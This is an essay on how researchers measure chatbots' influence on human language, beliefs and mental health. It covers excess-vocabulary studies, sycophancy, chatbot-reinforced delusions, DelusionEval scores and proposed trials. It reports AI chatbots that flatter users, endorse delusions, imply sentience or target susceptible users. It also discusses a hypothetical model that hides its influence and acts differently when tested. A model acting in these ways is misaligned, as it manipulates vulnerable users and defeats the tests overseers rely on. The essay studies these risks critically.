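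Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, took the idea from studies of the Covid pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They did the same with words in more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), explains the method:

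1. For each word, find the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022.
2. Extend the line between those two years to 2024, which gives the share to expect if nothing unusual happened.
3. Compare the expected share with the real one.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. In the same comparison for each year from 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by even one point.

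Kobak and colleagues also had to rule out other causes. The pandemic had made some words suddenly more common too, but almost all of them were about the pandemic itself, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". The newly popular words were nearly all stylistic, mostly verbs and adjectives that ChatGPT is known to use often. A discovery in biology would not explain why scientists in every field started writing "showcasing". They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

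That was a minimum, because an AI-edited abstract need not contain any of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure. Let *p* be the share of papers that would contain a word without AI, and *q* the share that do contain it. If AI edited a share *b* of papers, and every one of those contained the word, then:

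*q* = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b*, so *b* = (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. If every AI-edited abstract contained "these", this 17-point gap would mean that about 25% of abstracts were AI-edited (17 divided by the 67% expected to lack the word). Not every edited abstract contains it, so the true share must be higher. The researchers therefore counted papers with at least one word from a long list, since nearly every edited paper would contain one. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI writing or editing by the end of 2025.

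All this shows that scientists use AI to write, not that AI has changed how they think or talk. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that some of the same words had become more common in conference talks, but the speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had polished.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted conversation in 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, then used it to predict how often the word would have been spoken without ChatGPT. By 13 to 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts were using "delve" about 44% more than predicted. The rise was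 much smaller in a general sample of podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot secretly favored one of two ordinary words for the same thing, such as "mug" over "cup". Later, when people described new pictures with no chatbot present, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

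After people learned that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, they started to avoid it. Its use on podcasts fell from mid-2024 and ended about 35% below the predicted level in the general sample. OpenAI's newer models also use the word less, which probably contributed. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than predicted, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as signs of ChatGPT.

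### Changes with nothing to compare them to

Kobak and colleagues could find the change because a library had kept abstracts from every year since 2010 in the same form, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. They didn't need to suspect "delve" in advance, because they could check some 26,600 words and see which had suddenly become much more common.

Few beliefs leave a record like this. Suppose ChatGPT has made people slightly more confident that their business ideas are brilliant. To find out, we would need to know how confident similar people were in 2021, and nobody seems to have asked them every year. Pollsters regularly ask some questions, such as how far people trust the government, but a poll of ordinary size would be too small to detect a one-point change.

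The change in vocabulary was also easier to notice because it was fast. AI-favoured words rose so quickly after 2022 that ordinary fashion was an unlikely explanation. If a chatbot moved people's opinions by a tenth of a point each year, the change would be hard to distinguish from the way opinions drift anyway.

Holzwarth and colleagues built a good baseline by using writing from 2018 to 2022 to predict how scientists would have written in 2025 without chatbots, but they acknowledge that such predictions become less reliable every year. Some people now imitate AI's style without using it, while others deliberately avoid it. By 2035, nobody will be able to say with much confidence how scientists would have written without chatbots. The same problem will affect any belief that researchers start measuring only after most people have used chatbots for years.

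### How reassuring is a small effect?

The eight-week experiment should make people less worried about a company secretly using its chatbot to change people's votes. The researchers chose an easy subject, paid people to have ten conversations a week and added features to steer them towards economics, but still barely changed anyone's mind. Elections would be harder to influence. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to follow politics closely, which makes their views harder to change. A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but then more users would notice.

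A real campaign might have even less effect than the experiment did, because it would push everyone in the same direction, including those who already agreed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that an AI arguing for those views made people more confident in them.

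A one-point change would still matter if it were real and widespread. Among 100 million voters, a million would give a different answer. None of them could tell they were part of that million, since each would have heard a reasonable argument and found it convincing. In 2016, Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one percentage point each. An influence of this size could have decided those states without any voter noticing it.

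The experiment also provides little evidence about influence that doesn't depend on a particular subject. A chatbot can mention basic income only when it is relevant, but it can flatter the user in any conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice made people surer that they had been right in their own quarrels. If chatbots are changing many people's views, flattery seems a more likely route than secret arguments about policy, because it needs no hidden instruction and people enjoy it.

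The results of one policy over eight weeks also don't set a limit on what a more capable system could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Most participants never used Claude Sonnet 5, the more advanced of the platform's two models. In a preliminary test of open persuasion, it had moved people by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for the default model. A better model might recognise more opportunities to persuade, or learn which arguments work on a particular user. So far nobody has shown that a model can do this in everyday use without arousing suspicion, and greater skill in an open argument would not by itself get people to have one.

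## Could an AI come to leave no conspicuous victims, and what would then reveal its influence?

People noticed chatbot-reinforced delusions because some users died, went into hospital or ended up in court. A chatbot could stop producing cases like these and still change how its other users think. Companies might fix only the failures that cause scandals, or training might favour chatbots that people seldom complain about. A capable model might also hide its influence on purpose. Some evidence suggests that scandals affect what companies fix and that users' comfort affects training. Deliberate concealment is still only a hypothesis, since nobody has found a model doing it.

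### Fixing what causes a scandal

OpenAI's study with MIT led the company's safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT help its heaviest users by prompting them to take a break during marathon sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some people. The doubts were reasonable, since the study found only a correlation between heavy use and harm. But a break reminder is a small change, and OpenAI added it only once there were known victims.

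When OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in October 2025, it also began with the most severe problems, choosing psychosis and mania because their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. Its definitions also covered milder signs, such as isolated delusions. OpenAI designed a later safeguard to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. According to OpenAI, this safeguard left replies in everyday chats broadly the same.

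A company should help suicidal users before it turns to users who are overconfident about their business plans. But it may stop there, because as deaths and hospital stays become rarer, journalists and lawyers will have fewer cases to pursue, and the company will have less reason to work on milder harms.

### Rewarding chatbots that people don't complain about

Users' reactions can make a chatbot too agreeable even without a scandal. In a small example Anthropic described in December 2025, it took real conversations in which older Claude models may have been sycophantic and had newer models write the next reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to tone. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

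Some of those conversations may have needed no correction, so 10% is probably not as bad as it sounds. Opus 4.5 also did very well in tests that began with a fresh conversation. Still, Anthropic made Opus 4.5 less argumentative than Haiku 4.5, and it was less likely to correct a conversation that had already gone wrong.

Companies don't always choose the more comfortable option. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 even though, in its tests, the model gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies (too discouraging or moralising) than Sonnet 4.6. It was also much less sycophantic.

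Training on feedback could also lead a chatbot to treat some people differently. In 2024, researchers using simulated users found that models trained on user feedback could learn to single out the susceptible ones. That experiment is now old, and it did not show that any commercial chatbot had learned to do this. Later work by Sharma and colleagues suggests that real ratings could reward such behavior, because users gave above-average approval to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs.

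Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted giving in when challenged as sycophancy. Conversations without a challenge therefore had one less way to be scored as sycophantic.

If a chatbot learned to flatter only the people who enjoy flattery, it would draw fewer complaints but have about as much influence as before. The users most likely to object would get sensible answers and have nothing to report.

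### A model that avoids notice on purpose

In Demski's most pessimistic trajectory, a model influences people subtly because obvious influence would get it into trouble. Such a model would need an aim that persisted across conversations and a good idea of what people would notice. It would also have to behave differently when it thought someone was testing it.

There is evidence for only part of this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. A model can recognise tests without having a goal of secretly influencing users.

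The hypothesis matters mostly because it affects how far we can trust a test. A good test will find mild flattery that a company has neglected, but not flattery that a model hides during tests.

In an October 2025 New York Times essay (published in India by DT Next as *Moral hazard*), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler argued that AI's harms to mental health can be seen and measured, unlike future dangers such as AI systems that deceive people. He thinks companies should first show that they can manage these simpler risks.

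### Would fixing the extreme cases fix the rest?

Fixes made in response to scandals might also reduce less visible harm. If severe delusions and mild overconfidence both come from sycophancy, a company that trains its chatbot to stop encouraging delusions might also make ordinary users less overconfident, even if it never considers them.

Anthropic's results give this some support. In simulated conversations, its three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. Its later work on personal guidance also suggests that an improvement in one subject can spread to others. Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that made Claude give in to people asking about their relationships, then wrote artificial scenarios containing them. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published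 principles. After this training, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that this training caused the improvement.

However, Anthropic started with an everyday problem. The reply holds only if improvement spreads in the other direction, from crises to everyday conversations, and that probably depends on how the company fixes the crises. Making the chatbot less agreeable in general should benefit ordinary users. But if the company trains it to recognise signs of psychosis and respond differently when they appear, users without those signs may get as much flattery as before.

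To find out, a company could publish how often each version of its chatbot supports a delusion when a user shows signs of one, and how often it agrees without good reason in a random sample of ordinary chats. Researchers could also use each version to repeat Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal quarrels, to see whether its advice still makes people surer that they were right. If support for delusions fell by 90% and the other two measures barely changed, the fix would have reached only the visible cases. If all three fell together, the reply would be largely correct.

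### Methods that need no victims

Anthropic's guidance study shows what random sampling can find. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The sycophantic conversations were about 1 in 190 of the 639,000, and almost none of them would have been newsworthy.

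Relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic guidance chats, so Anthropic worked on those first. It could make that choice only because it knew the totals. If it had relied on news reports, it might have started with spirituality, where the rate of sycophancy is higher and the stories are stranger.

But a sample of conversations doesn't show what happened to the users afterward. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot measure whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Sampling one conversation per person also hides any change that builds up over months. And a classifier for sycophancy will miss other kinds of influence, no matter how many conversations the company runs it on.

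Running the same test conversations on every version of a model keeps the users the same, so changes in the model are easier to see. Anthropic does this by having one Claude model play a troubled user for dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcript. It has released a public version called Petri. Repeated tests can also show where a newer model is worse. Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5, including slightly more bad replies to harmful requests than recent Claude models had given.

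Most automated tests query a model through its API, which gives software direct access, and their results may not carry over to the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some held through the API and others through ChatGPT's ordinary interface. The two access methods gave very different results. In the ordinary interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

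Companies also tend to write tests for failures they already know about. OpenAI built its tests for emotional reliance and delusions around cases its existing models handled poorly. This is a sensible way to make a hard test, but it can't reveal a problem nobody has thought of.

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers don't have to know how a chatbot influences people. If users of one model end up lonelier or more suspicious than users of another, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the choice of model caused the difference. A control group let Velez and colleagues measure how little effect their hidden arguments had.

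A trial that compares two chatbots can detect only the difference between them. If both flatter people equally, both groups of users will change by the same amount and the trial will show no effect. Adding a group with no chatbot would solve this, but some of its members would probably use one anyway, and all of them would still read emails and articles that other people had written with AI. Trials also miss outcomes that nobody asks about, and most are too small and short to detect rare or slow harms.

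Slow changes are easier to track with a panel, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions for years. Suppose researchers had been asking panel members since 2021 how special they thought their ideas were. They could compare members who took up chatbots with those who didn't, and check whether the two groups' answers had already been diverging before then. But members choose whether to use a chatbot, so something else in their lives could explain the difference, as with heavy use in OpenAI and MIT's trial. A panel that began now would also have few members who had never used a chatbot.

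### Adler's call for regular figures

Adler's essay appeared the day after OpenAI published its estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. He welcomed the figures as a small step but objected, as quoted by Deepfake Watch, that OpenAI had released them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Nobody outside the company could tell whether the rates were improving. He wants companies to report on mental health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other safety data.

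A fixed schedule would also make it harder to publish only good news. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes an earlier post in which Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. A Georgetown Law critique (2025) points out that OpenAI chose its own measures, did not describe its method in detail and did not commit to regular updates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) contains no new rates, and the company does not appear to have published any since.

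OpenAI has warned that future figures may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps improving its methods. It could largely solve that problem by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a month whenever it changes classifiers. Readers could then see how much of a rise or fall came from the new classifier.

Even perfect quarterly figures would not show to what extent ChatGPT causes the distress they measure, a question Platformer raised when the first figures came out. The figures would be most useful for spotting a sudden change when OpenAI releases or withdraws a model, and they would cover only the problems OpenAI had decided to count.

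### What 19 harmed users' chats contain

Outside researchers have had to work with the conversations that people give them. The largest such collection is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study that found many of its participants through the Human Line Project. The collection contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it.

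The researchers read samples of the chats and listed 53 kinds of message that seemed important, then refined these to 28 "codes". Some codes describe what the user does, such as expressing a delusion or assigning the chatbot personhood, and others describe what the chatbot does, such as claiming to have feelings or dismissing evidence against the user's theory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 for each code, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, and the rest required a 9.

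Users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of theirs, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

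When the team checked 560 of the scores by hand, Gemini's scores matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some codes, and barely better than chance for messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities. Because the subject was sensitive, two of the researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

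The study describes in detail how these conversations went wrong, but it has no ordinary conversations to compare them with. The most familiar kind of flattery it found, repeating the user's point back with approval, may be nearly as common when people ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter. The researchers also left out chats with no evidence of delusions, so anyone harmed in some other way could not have influenced the list of codes. Moore and colleagues say that the codes describe their participants and cannot be used to decide whether a conversation is delusional.

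They ask companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases as well as confirmed harm. This would help correct the bias towards extreme cases, because the data would include people whose use looked worrying but who suffered no visible harm.

### How newer models handle the same conversations

In August 2026, much the same team turned these chats into a test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users. For each user message, a newer model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows one of 16 chatbot behaviours from the earlier study. Each new reply is based on the original transcript, so the newer model's earlier replies don't affect the rest of the conversation.

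The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original chatbot behaved that way, so these rates are far higher than they would be in normal use. All the models except GPT-4o came out in the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
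| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses a delusion | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
| Attributes grand significance | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Implies that it is sentient | 45.4 | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| Affirms or encourages the user's views | 88.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Discourages self-harm when the user raises it | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions 97% less often than GPT-4o, but it affirmed the user's views only 30% less often. We would expect roughly this pattern if a company worked hardest on the behavior that caused the scandal. But attributing grand significance is also a kind of flattery, and GPT-5.4 did it 85% less often, so the improvement was not confined to delusions. Some of the remaining affirmation may be harmless, since a tactful reply to someone with a delusion might begin by praising them for asking.

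Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o did, so chatbots have not all become safer over time. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, nor were models that reasoned at length before replying. A low rate of flattery doesn't guarantee safety. The small model Qwen3.5-9B affirmed the user's views in only 31.1% of its replies but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%.

Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who raised it, and in 41.1% when the researchers included 350 more messages from the real conversation before the excerpt.

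The test may also make chatbots look better than they are in practice. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of its replies when the researchers reran it, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected the original chatbot's worst moments. But the test also left out the ordinary ChatGPT product's standing instructions and its ability to remember earlier conversations.

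DelusionEval is cheap enough to repeat whenever a company releases a model. A single run cost between $34 and $228, depending on the model.

A good score would still show only that a chatbot avoids the behaviours that harmed these 18 people. Velez and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to argue about basic income. Arguing for a policy is not one of the 16 behaviours, so those instructions would probably not have changed its score. A chatbot that made people a little less likely to phone their friends, or a little quicker to give up on a difficult book, could also score well if it never praised anyone too much.

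### Measuring what happens to the users

An influence that fits none of these codes would still make a chatbot's users different from other people. A developer could find such differences by randomly assigning volunteers to its current chatbot, an older version, a competitor's chatbot or none for six months or more. Those given a chatbot would use it for their usual purposes. This would also help with the hypothetical model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because the conversations would be real and the evidence would come from the volunteers' lives.

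Somebody other than the developer should choose the questions and collect the answers. If the company knew the questions in advance, it could train its chatbot to do well on them, and if it controlled the results, it could withhold bad ones. An outside team could also ask volunteers directly how many friends they saw last week, so it would depend less on AI judges, which Anthropic and the Stanford researchers both used to score chatbots' replies. An AI judge may miss faults it shares with the chatbot it is scoring.

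The questions should go well beyond delusions. They could cover how sure people are of their opinions, how they get on with their families, how they spend their money and whether they still change their minds when someone disagrees. With enough questions, a few differences will appear by chance, so the team would need to repeat any surprising result with new volunteers.

OpenAI and MIT's month-long trial had some of these features, but OpenAI's own researchers helped run it, and it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.
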